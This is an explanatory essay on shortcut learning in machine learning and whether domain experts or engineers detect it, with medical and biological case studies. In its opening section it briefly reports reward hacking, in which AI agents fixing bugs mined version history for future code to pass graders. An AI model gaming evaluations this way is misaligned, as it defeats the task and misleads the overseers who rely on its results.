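# Who can notice an AI system's shortcut when evaluators lack the domain expertise

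## What a shortcut is and what it takes to notice one

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of written rules. A developer who wants a program to find disease on X-rays collects thousands of X-rays, each with its correct diagnosis, called a label. A training procedure then adjusts the program, or model, until its answers agree with the labels. Because the procedure measures only this agreement, the model will often learn an easier way to reach it than the one the developer had in mind, if the examples allow one. A shortcut is a feature or strategy like this, which earns a good score on the available test without the ability the test was meant to measure.

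Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, retell a story that one of them heard in the early 1990s, about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. Rats have crude colour vision at best, and these rats were smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared.

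The smell of the paint was a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which the task is to estimate a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand. If the hospital's tag happens to appear mostly on children's X-rays, the tag predicts age despite having no clinical connection to it. A spurious feature can be present in the data without doing any damage. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

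When a system acts rather than only classifies, taking shortcuts is usually called reward hacking. The system earns reward or passes a grader while defeating the purpose of the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward for success. NIST, the US standards agency, describes several recent cases in a late 2025 web page on cheating in AI evaluations. In one, AI agents asked to fix bugs in real software searched the project's version history and found information about the future state of the code.

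An evaluator has to decide that a result like this does not count. The evaluator is the person or system that judges whether a model's output, or the way the model reached it, is acceptable, such as a radiologist, an engineer comparing scores, a program that runs automatic checks, or another AI model. Evaluators differ in their domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject the model works on (radiology, number theory, the programming of graphics chips) as distinct from knowledge of machine learning. An evaluator often has one without the other. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis, due to be used in a hospital, and does not know that it works by reading hospital tags.

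### Why a good test score does not reveal a shortcut

The standard test that developers run on their models guards against memorisation rather than shortcuts. They shuffle the data, train the model on one part and keep the rest back. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on the part it has never seen. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that if nobody has used the test data to choose the model, the test score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future cases from the same distribution (the same source with the same mix of cases). The theory offers no guarantee for cases from anywhere else.

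Geirhos and colleagues showed the consequence with a toy example, in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules pass any test that uses pictures from the same source, so telling them apart requires pictures for which they give different answers.

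A model that relies on a shortcut can still be highly accurate. Suppose a hospital has chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out of the chest, and 80 of the 100 patients already have one. None of the other 900 patients does. A model that detects only drains would answer "collapsed lung" for the 80 and "no collapsed lung" for everyone else. It would be right about those 80 and the 900 without a collapsed lung, making it 98% accurate, but it would miss all 20 untreated patients, the ones a doctor most needs to know about.

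Splitting the data at random does not help, because each half will contain about 50 collapsed lungs, about 40 of them with drains, and the score will again be about 98%. Worse, a developer who compares models by this score can end up choosing the shortcut. Suppose a rival model bases its answers on the lungs themselves, finds 90 of the 100 collapses and raises a false alarm on 45 of the 900 healthy patients. It is right in 945 cases, or 94.5%, so it scores lower than the drain detector, though it would probably find about 18 of the 20 patients whom the drain detector misses.

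The invented figures follow a real pattern. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports far worse performance on collapsed lungs without a drain. Kina and Petersen measured the gap in their own model in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). The model scored 0.995 where drains matched the diagnosis and 0.226 where they did not, on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Newer models can show the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) found that several large pretrained models did no better than random guessing on small, undrained collapses when only a simple classifier was added on top.

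Sorting the errors by whether the patient has a drain would immediately reveal the hypothetical model's shortcut, but only if someone has recorded which patients have drains. CheXpert, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, doesn't include that information, so Kina and Petersen had to train a separate model to supply it.

Collecting more data does not remove shortcuts of this kind either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. If every picture of a waterbird in a collection carries a photographer's signature, better sampling will break the link. But waterbirds tend to be near water, and patients with collapsed lungs tend to get drains, so even a perfectly representative sample will contain those links. A careful statistician who knows nothing about birds might well catch the signature,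 but the

water and the drain would look like real regularities, which they are.

### Three steps of noticing

Noticing a shortcut takes three steps: making the feature or strategy visible, judging it illegitimate, and confirming that the model depends on it. In the rat laboratory, somebody had to think of the smell of the paint, somebody had to judge it irrelevant to an experiment on colour vision, and the experimenters had to remove it and see what happened. Domain expertise about what a rat's eye can do made the result suspicious in the first place.

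To make a feature visible, an evaluator needs access to the images, the training data, or a log of what an agent did, or a tool for looking inside the model. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. An engineer with no medical training can produce one and see that the bright area lies over a thin tube beside the lung.

Whether the tube matters is a separate question that takes subject knowledge to answer. The engineer has to know that the tube is a drain and that doctors insert it after they have found the collapse, so a patient who has one is already being treated. Without those facts, the engineer could reasonably take the bright area as a good sign, because it is in the chest, close to the lung, and marks something that sick patients have and healthy ones lack.

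To confirm a suspected shortcut, the evaluator changes the suspected feature, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the model's answer changes. This step is necessary because even a glaring spurious feature in the data does not prove that the model uses it. The test requires being able to run the model and to edit or select its inputs, and an engineer can do it alone once someone has named the feature.

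The steps can happen in a different order, and different people can take them. A bad result at a second hospital may show that something is wrong months before anyone works out which feature is to blame. That result may also come too late to be useful. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) points out that shortcuts can go unnoticed until a model is in use, because data from elsewhere may not exist, which is a pressing problem for rare or new diseases. The paper describes a model that relies on clinicians' handwritten notes on X-rays, notes that will be missing when the model has to work on new images.

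### A confirming test in numbers

Adebayo and colleagues needed models whose shortcuts they knew for certain, in order to test whether various explanation methods would reveal them. They made such models by contaminating the training data, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check that a model really had come to depend on one of these signals, they defined a spurious score. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

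SC(c, j) = P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the class that the model assigns to an image x, c is the suspected feature, x + c is the same image with the feature added, and j is the class that appeared with the feature in training. The score is how often the model's answer changes to j when the feature is added to images that lack it and that the model does not already put in class j. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any of their three signals, and "normal" if the score stayed below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

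In the invented hospital, 920 X-rays show no drain (900 from healthy patients and 20 from untreated ones), and the drain detector answers "no collapsed lung" for all of them. Pasting a drain into each X-ray flips all 920 answers, so the detector scores 1. A model that based its answers on the lungs would keep most of them and score close to 0.

This test is hard to improve on for confirming a suspected shortcut, because it changes the model's input directly, yields a number, and requires no medical training to run. But the tester must already have a feature to add, and a model that passes for tags, stripes and blur may still depend on another feature that nobody thought of. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that people they had not told about possible signals did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whatever explanations they had. The test's cut-offs suit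 an experiment that needs clear cases at both ends of the scale, but they leave a model with a score of 0.4 unclassified, even though a hospital would surely want to know about it.

A high score also doesn't prove that the model is relying on a shortcut. If the engineer pasted in the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, a competent model would change its answer just as readily, and it should. The score is calculated the same way for the drain and the lung edge, so telling which one is a shortcut takes knowledge from outside the test. Adebayo and colleagues write, "Domain expertise is ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious."

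### Spurious for what purpose?

That remark assumes there is a fact for the expert to know. Others hold that "spurious" describes a relation between the data and somebody's purpose. Statistics has a fixed definition, under which a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other and the link is due to chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used the word in a causal sense. The rest mostly relied on one or more of four working meanings. The right-hand column of the table applies each meaning to the invented drain detector.

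| A feature is spurious if it ... | Papers (of 287) | The drain |
|---|---|---|
| does not carry over to new data | 126 | Fails on untreated patients, but works on a ward where every collapse has a drain |
| is not relevant to the task | 104 | Spurious: it is a treatment and no part of the disease |
| leads to harm | 80 | Spurious: the model misses patients who need help |
| is not what a person would use | 53 | Doubtful: a radiologist also draws conclusions from a drain |
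| is not causally linked to the label | 12 | Doubtful: the collapse is the reason for the drain |

The meanings can conflict even in a textbook case, and the causal one is less useful than it seems. Bell and Wang note that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the moon's phase governs both. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends. Geirhos and colleagues had already said that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they added that people often have clear expectations about it. NIST takes the same view of cheating by agents. The validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's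 intent, which is a separate question from whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

A change of task can turn a spurious feature into a relevant one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the waterbirds example to show this. If the task is sorting birds by habitat instead of anatomy, the water in the background becomes relevant and the bird's own features become spurious. Similarly, a hospital searching its archive for patients treated for a collapsed lung would find a model that detects drains useful.

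The setting matters as much as the task. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a model is robust only to certain changes, within a certain range, and up to a tolerance that depends on how much harm errors do. That tolerance is lower for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent publishers. If the drain detector is used in an emergency department where one patient in ten has a collapsed lung and nobody has a drain yet, it will miss every collapsed lung and still be 90% accurate. Somebody has to decide whether the tolerance applies to the share of collapsed lungs it finds or to its overall accuracy.

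The verdict is still not arbitrary, because once the purpose is settled as finding collapsed lungs that still need treatment, facts about patients and doctors make the drain a bad guide. A hospital manager can state that purpose, but seeing that a drain does not serve it takes medical knowledge. So the remark by Adebayo and colleagues holds in a narrower form, in which expertise is needed to judge whether a feature serves a purpose that others may have set. The first row of the table suggests that evaluators could sometimes do without even this expertise, because data from the right setting can show that a feature fails without anyone understanding why, although somebody must still know which setting is right.

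The drain is also an easy case because doctors know exactly why it is there. Grote and colleagues observe that people often understand the causal relationships in a domain only partially, and that outside the paradigm cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship threatens a model's robustness or supports it. If nobody understands where a predictive feature comes from, a radiologist may be little better able than the engineer to judge whether it is a shortcut.

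## Who noticed the known cases

Writers on shortcuts keep citing the same few cases, most from medicine and biology. In nearly all of them, someone who knew the subject helped expose the shortcut, though at different points. In the oldest case, the people building the models became suspicious first.

### Shortcuts that medical care leaves in the data

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Random guessing would score 0.5. The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia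 patient's risk of death.

In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained where the rule came from in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a model that used it to decide who needed a hospital bed might have denied one to asthmatic patients, whose lower death rate was due to hospital treatment.

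*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives a fuller account of who noticed. The modellers found the rule odd without any help ("You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule") and raised it at the next project meeting. After thinking it over, the doctors said that it was probably a true pattern. They explained the intensive care, and added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Without the doctors' explanation, the modellers would have had no way to tell whether the rule was a fluke, a medical discovery or a danger.

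The team reasoned that if the simple system had learned the rule, the neural networks surely had too, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. They knew of several ways to repair a network that had learned it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they worried about similar patterns that they could not see. They chose logistic regression instead. It also treated asthma as lowering risk, but through a single number that anyone could change.

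Their worry proved justified two decades later, when Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. They trained a new kind of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and shows most of these contributions as simple graphs. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised. (Caruana's 2017 account lists heart disease, rather than chronic lung disease, alongside chest pain.) Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, but left this for further investigation. The original project had doctors who could have explained these patterns, but nobody asked them because the rule-based system had produced no rules about the patterns.

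A domain expert both noticed and explained the chest drain shortcut. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist who later wrote a doctoral thesis on medical AI, began by checking the quality of CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A program had labelled the images by searching radiologists' written reports for keywords. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2022) describes looking through about 100 images from each class before checking a further sample in detail. In the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) class, 80% of the positive cases had a chest drain. In many of them the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the drain had worked.

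In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the same collection and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. Oakden-Rayner then recorded which test images showed drains. The model scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 on those without. A radiologist would know that this gap was alarming because a collapsed lung can kill if it hasn't been treated with a drain, while a treated one is usually harmless.

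The gap between the two scores is not enough to show that the model was relying on chest drains, because wrong labels could account for part of the poor result. Oakden-Rayner judged that only 60% of the drain-free images labelled as pneumothorax (collapsed lung) really showed the condition. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from experiments in which a model was more confident of a pneumothorax when an X-ray showed a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

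Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later tested whether a program could have made the discovery without a radiologist, by grouping the pneumothorax images according to the model's internal representation of them. In the group with many errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few. The difference is striking, but the program doesn't label the groups, so somebody still has to recognise that drains distinguish them. The same procedure failed to separate the relevant subgroups in a collection of limb X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* also used an automatic search for subgroups, but its hypothesis about drains drew partly on earlier work, so it was not an independent discovery.

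Oakden-Rayner concluded that such problems "can only be overcome by the direct application of medical knowledge". Another fault in CXR14 supports this conclusion. Most people who know the word "emphysema" think of a lung disease, but doctors also use it for air trapped under the skin. In 86% of the images labeled emphysema, the patient had air under the skin. An engineer who did not know the second meaning would have had no reason to question the label.

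The well-known skin cancer cases are harder to use as evidence. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* mentions a network for diagnosing malignant skin lesions that was actually detecting a ruler, which appeared for scale in images of cancerous lesions. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, cite a 2019 experiment by Winkler and colleagues, published in a dermatology journal, in which adding surgical ink marks to skin images could reverse a network's output. Both accounts are brief and secondhand, and neither identifies who first became suspicious. Anyone can see that a ruler is not part of the skin, so medical knowledge would help mainly in guessing beforehand that rulers and ink appear more often beside lesions that worry a doctor.

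### Predictions that made no biological sense

In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that tumours carry distinctive mixtures of microbes. They analysed genetic data from 17,625 samples and found a microbial signature in 32 of 33 types of cancer. Most of their models for telling cancers apart, or tumours from healthy tissue, were 95% to 100% accurate.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious when they saw which microbes the models relied on. Some were species that nobody had reported in humans, including ones that live in the ocean, on plants or in extreme environments. Their objection relied on knowledge of biology, and the models' accuracy was no evidence against it.

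Finding the cause of the error took a different kind of knowledge. Most of Gihawi's team worked in computational biology, and one of their laboratories had developed Kraken, the program that Poore and colleagues had used to assign fragments of DNA to species. The DNA in a tumour sample is overwhelmingly human. Poore and colleagues had removed the fragments that matched the human genome, but this imperfect matching left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. Kraken then compared the remaining fragments with a database that contained no human genome but included many draft bacterial genomes, some of which mistakenly contain stretches of human DNA. Human fragments matched these stretches, so Kraken counted them as bacteria. When Gihawi and colleagues repeated the bladder cancer analysis with a cleaner database, the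 average count for *Streptococcus* fell from 560,000 fragments per sample to 36.

Gihawi and colleagues traced the models' success in telling one cancer from another to normalisation, a statistical adjustment meant to remove differences between batches of samples, rather than to the inflated counts. One genus of virus, *Hepandensovirus*, had a raw count of zero in 17,624 of the 17,625 samples. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 samples from one cancer of the adrenal gland had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples from anywhere else had a value that low. The adjustment had in effect marked the samples from that cancer, and the virus became the most heavily weighted feature in one of the models for recognising it. A statistician who had never heard of the virus could have caught this, because a count that is zero in almost every sample cannot distinguish one cancer from another.

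An earlier study had pointed out both the artificial signals and the implausible microbes before Gihawi and colleagues did, according to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*. Other specialists had accepted the results. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* counts at least a dozen studies that used data from the original paper, which has since been retracted. The original authors defend their approach in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing validation in an independent group of patients.

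Tumours may still contain microbes that matter, even though these models failed. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* reanalysed the same tumour data and found that many widely reported links between microbes and cancer were unreliable but that some held up. One of these involved a bacterium that made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory. An expert who had dismissed all such links as implausible would have been wrong about that one.

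The enzyme case depended even more on detailed knowledge of the subject. About a quarter of the proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* have no precisely known function. The developers of the model DeepECTransformer used it to give more than 450 of them an enzyme code, a four-part number that specifies a chemical reaction, and confirmed three of the predictions in the laboratory. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) then checked 453 predictions one by one against databases and the published literature. Most of the team came from departments of microbiology or biochemistry.

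They found that 121 of the predicted codes were already in UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, and that 87% of these were in the version that supplied the model's training data. The model could therefore have memorised about 105 of the supposed discoveries. This is a shortcut if the purpose is to find unknown functions, and someone who knows no biochemistry could expose it by comparing two versions of the database. Another 15 predictions matched functions that the database described without a full code, and 27 were vaguer than the existing entries.

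The team judged the remaining 290 predictions by hand. They marked a prediction as wrong if experiments had shown that another protein performs the predicted function with no backup, if *E. coli* is known to lack that function, or if published work pointed to a different function for the protein. These checks required knowledge of *E. coli* as a whole, because a prediction can look sensible for a protein considered alone and still fail all three.

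One group of errors involved paralogs, proteins that descend from a duplicated gene and still look alike but may have different functions. A model that relies on general resemblance between proteins would be expected to make these errors, but a list of errors cannot prove that the model works this way. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues marked predictions as uncertain where the literature left room for doubt.

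### Copyright tags on horses

The best-known counterexample comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs used for years in an object-recognition contest. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag in the lower left corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) and related work from 2016 showed that a classifier recognised horses by this tag and failed without it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked mainly in machine learning and electrical engineering, and they did not need to consult an expert on horses.

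The table compares the cases. The entries for rulers and ink are thin because they rest on later accounts.

| Case | Who became suspicious | Background | What they looked at | What gave the shortcut away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | The modellers, who then asked doctors | Machine learning; medicine | A readable rule | Asthma is dangerous, and hospitals treat it aggressively |
| Chest drains | Oakden-Rayner | Radiology, then research on AI | X-rays and a model's errors | A drain is a treatment |
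| Rulers and ink on skin | Unclear | Ink: study in a dermatology journal | Ink: images with marks added | They are not part of the lesion |
| Microbes in tumours | Gihawi and colleagues, and an earlier study | Mostly computational biology | The microbes the models relied on | Some had never been found in people |
| Enzyme functions | de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues | Mostly microbiology and biochemistry | 453 individual predictions | What other *E. coli* proteins already do |
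| Tags on horses | Lapuschkin and colleagues | Machine learning and engineering | What influenced the classifier | A tag is not part of a horse |

An obvious explanation for the last row is that engineers can notice a shortcut without domain experts when everybody knows the subject. It partly fits the asthma rule too, because most people know that asthma is bad for the lungs and can see that the rule is strange.

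But the horse case shows that common knowledge is not enough. Everyone who organised or entered the contest knew what a horse looks like, but the tags went unnoticed for many years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The contestants couldn't see what the classifier was using. With a saliency map, a single photograph can be enough to reveal that it was using the tag.

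Engineers also find shortcuts in subjects they may know little about. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a set of 11,223 photographs of the retina, assembled to train models to recognise eye diseases. The images of diabetic retinopathy, which is caused by diabetes, came from a source that stored images 1,024 pixels wide, while the images in all the other categories came from sources that used 512. A rule based only on image width, which someone could discover without knowing anything about retinas, correctly sorted 99.98% of the images into diabetic retinopathy or something else.

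It seems to matter less whether the evaluator knows the task than whether the evaluator knows the thing that gives the answer away. Copyright tags, file widths and the stamped values in the cancer data are all traces of how people collected or processed the data, and engineers handle such traces every day. The same goes for the marks by which a model can recognise which hospital took an X-ray. A drain or an ocean microbe means something only to a person who knows medicine or biology. (In the programming of graphics chips the distinction disappears, because the engineers are the domain experts.)

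This account also explains why an expert can take part in a discovery that didn't require one. Physics World describes a study in which a specialist radiologist inspected 500 heat maps from a model trained on X-rays of arms and hands. In 89% of them, the model had focused on the printed labels that identify the radiographer or mark left and right. The researchers already suspected the labels, and recognising printed text doesn't require a radiologist's training. Covering the labels raised the model's score only from 0.844 to 0.857, so they probably mattered less to its answers than the heat maps suggested.

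The boundary between the two kinds of shortcut is not always sharp. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) repeated the horse experiment with a different type of model and found that bars, grids and fences also received high scores. Like the drains, fences really do tend to be found with what the model is meant to detect, in this case horses. Everyone knows enough about horses to see why the fence is there and why a horse detector should not depend on it.

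### Radiologists and data scientists compared

In the conference abstract *Dataset Examination by Radiologists Reduces Learning Shortcut Bias by AI*, Sarkar, Bajwa and Saraon (2024) directly compared how experts and engineers did with the same material, a comparison the individual cases cannot provide. They collected early-pandemic studies of models trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, obtained the public datasets and trained their own models. Saliency maps showed that some of these models relied on features outside the lungs, such as left and right markers or age-dependent differences in bone development. When they masked everything except the lungs, those models performed worse.

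They then gave samples of images from those datasets to a group of radiologists and a group of data scientists, who looked independently for possible shortcuts. The radiologists identified shortcuts at a higher rate (p = 0.039). If the two groups were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The abstract also reports a kappa of 0.79, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. This suggests the reviewers were fairly consistent, although the abstract doesn't specify which reviewers it compares.

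The result is in the direction Oakden-Rayner would predict, but it is weak evidence. Sarkar and colleagues describe it as preliminary and the study as ongoing. They give neither the number of reviewers nor the rates for the two groups, so the radiologists may have found slightly more shortcuts or several times as many. It would also help to know which shortcuts made the difference. A data scientist can spot a letter in the corner of an X-ray but probably wouldn't notice that the bones are still growing in one set of images but not in the other. If the radiologists' advantage came mostly from noticing bone growth, the study would support the distinction between traces of data handling and facts about the subject. If they were also better at noticing the letters, their advantage might simply come from having looked at many X-rays.

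The design limits how far the result extends in two ways. The reviewers looked at images rather than a model's behaviour, so the experiment compares how well they guess what a model might exploit. The reported examples also all lie outside the lungs, where a shortcut is relatively easy to recognise as irrelevant. A chest drain would be a harder test because it runs into the chest itself.

### Labelling a tube once somebody has named it

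A hospital that wants to check whether its models rely on drains needs someone to mark the drains on thousands of X-rays, and experts are expensive. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues gave this work to two data science students with no experience of medical images. The students learned what drains look like from a published guide to tubes on X-rays and a clinical guideline. They labelled the images independently, went over their disagreements, and stopped once they had 300 images of collapsed lungs with drains.

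The students' labels were good enough to reproduce Oakden-Rayner's finding on a different collection. A model trained on 24,000 images scored 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs in the test had drains and 0.77 when none did. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested the same kind of model on CXR14 images, using drain labels from Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, the score also fell, from 0.81 to 0.66.

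For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers, who had a background in data science but none in medicine, looked for drains in 3,709 images from CXR14 and kept the 3,543 for which both were certain of the answer. The team trained a drain detector on these labels. The best version scored 0.92 against labels by the non-experts and 0.90 against a radiologist's labels that the team had held back until near the end of the study. It scored 0.93 on another set of the radiologist's labels, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the annotators had practised on that set, so 0.90 is the safer figure.

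In a second collection, the non-experts distinguished four kinds of tube. Their agreement with the existing labels was almost perfect for tubes that enter the windpipe through the neck (a kappa of 0.91), substantial for chest drains (0.72), and only moderate for tubes that run through the nose to the stomach or through the mouth into the windpipe. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the existing labels, because a program had produced about 90% of them from written reports.

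Cheplygina and colleagues consider marking tubes easier than diagnosis, where even experts' labels sometimes agree poorly. They also warn that their annotators had put serious effort into reading medical literature, so the results might not carry over to people paid by the image. They insist that reliable evaluation of a model still needs experts.

Lay people can therefore do much of the work once an expert has identified the shortcut, at least for an object with a visible shape. But these studies do not show that lay people could have identified the shortcut themselves. The students looked for drains because Oakden-Rayner had found that drains mattered, and people with medical training made the guides that taught the students to recognise them.

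Once someone has named a shortcut, people who could not have found it themselves learn about it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the CXR14 images, but takes account of Oakden-Rayner's warning about patients who have already been treated. It repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist has outlined every collapsed lung.

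### What the record leaves out

Counting the rows of the table doesn't show whether domain experts are better than engineers at noticing shortcuts, because the table can contain only shortcuts that somebody noticed, and who noticed them depends partly on who was looking. Suppose radiologists examine 200 models and engineers examine 20, and each group finds a shortcut in one model out of ten. The published record will then contain 20 discoveries by radiologists and two by engineers, although the groups are equally good at noticing shortcuts.

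The record of known cases may well be skewed toward medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* suggests that people report strange mistakes by models less often outside medicine, possibly because the mistakes seem less serious there. Medicine also has a strong reason to check its models and many trained people to do it. One would therefore expect many of the famous cases to be medical, and many of the discoverers to be doctors, even if doctors had no special talent for the task.

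The shortcuts that nobody noticed are a bigger problem, because experts may be missing many that engineers would find, or the reverse. The pneumonia data provide a rare example of such a miss, which a later team found with a better tool. The doctors on the original project could explain the asthma rule as soon as they heard it, but the patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unnoticed in the same data for about 20 years. The specialists who reused the cancer data presumably knew as well as anyone which microbes live in people. In both cases the relevant knowledge was available, but it didn't help until somebody looked at what the models had learned.

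The people who found these shortcuts also don't represent the two groups well. Oakden-Rayner is a radiologist who does research on AI. Gihawi and colleagues combined a biological objection with inside knowledge of the software. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues knew microbiology, but they also adapted a method for explaining the model's predictions. Caruana worked with doctors. None of these cases involves a domain expert who knew nothing about machine learning and found a shortcut alone, so they cannot show what an ordinary radiologist would notice if a hospital installed a model and asked for their opinion of it.

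The cases do support the narrower claim that noticing particular shortcuts required domain knowledge. It is hard to see how anyone could have recognised the danger of the drain without knowing that it was a treatment, or rejected many of the enzyme predictions without knowing what the other proteins in *E. coli* do. Shortcuts that went unnoticed elsewhere don't weaken this claim, because it concerns what the evaluator had to know rather than how often experts succeed.

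## Showing experts what a model relies on

In the pneumonia project, the doctors' knowledge helped only with the pattern that the modellers could show them. Researchers have since built many tools that show what influenced a model's answer, and they call the output an explanation. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map or a counterfactual image, which shows how the picture would have to change for the model to answer differently.

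### Snow behind the wolves

One of the best-known demonstrations of a saliency map used a deliberately flawed model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

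They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions with a saliency map for each picture. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

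The maps came from LIME, a method that the same paper introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out a random selection of them, and records the model's score for the result. After many repetitions, it looks for a simple sum that reproduces the scores, in which each patch adds a fixed weight when it is visible and nothing when it is grey. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the weights that minimise

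Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Here z is a version of the photograph with some patches greyed out, f(z) is the model's score for it, and g(z) is a constant plus the weights of the visible patches. The factor π(z) gives more importance to versions that are closer to the original. LIME also limits how many patches can have a weight, so that a person can understand the result.

Suppose a photograph has three patches: an animal, some snow and some trees. The model's score for "wolf" is 0.90 for the whole picture, 0.20 without the snow, 0.85 without the animal and 0.90 without the trees. A constant of 0.15 and weights of 0.70 for the snow, 0.05 for the animal and zero for the trees fit these scores exactly, so a map of these weights highlights the snow. The weights describe the model's behaviour only for this photograph and slight variations of it, so a viewer needs to see maps for several photographs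 before drawing conclusions about the model.

Other saliency methods use the model's equations to calculate how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score. With either kind of map, the viewer must recognise what lies in the highlighted area and judge whether it should matter.

The husky experiment had no comparison group. The students looked at the same ten pictures twice, so some of them might have noticed the snow the second time without a map, and 12 had already noticed it the first time. The task also required no special knowledge of wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited machine learning students because it required some familiarity with spurious correlations.

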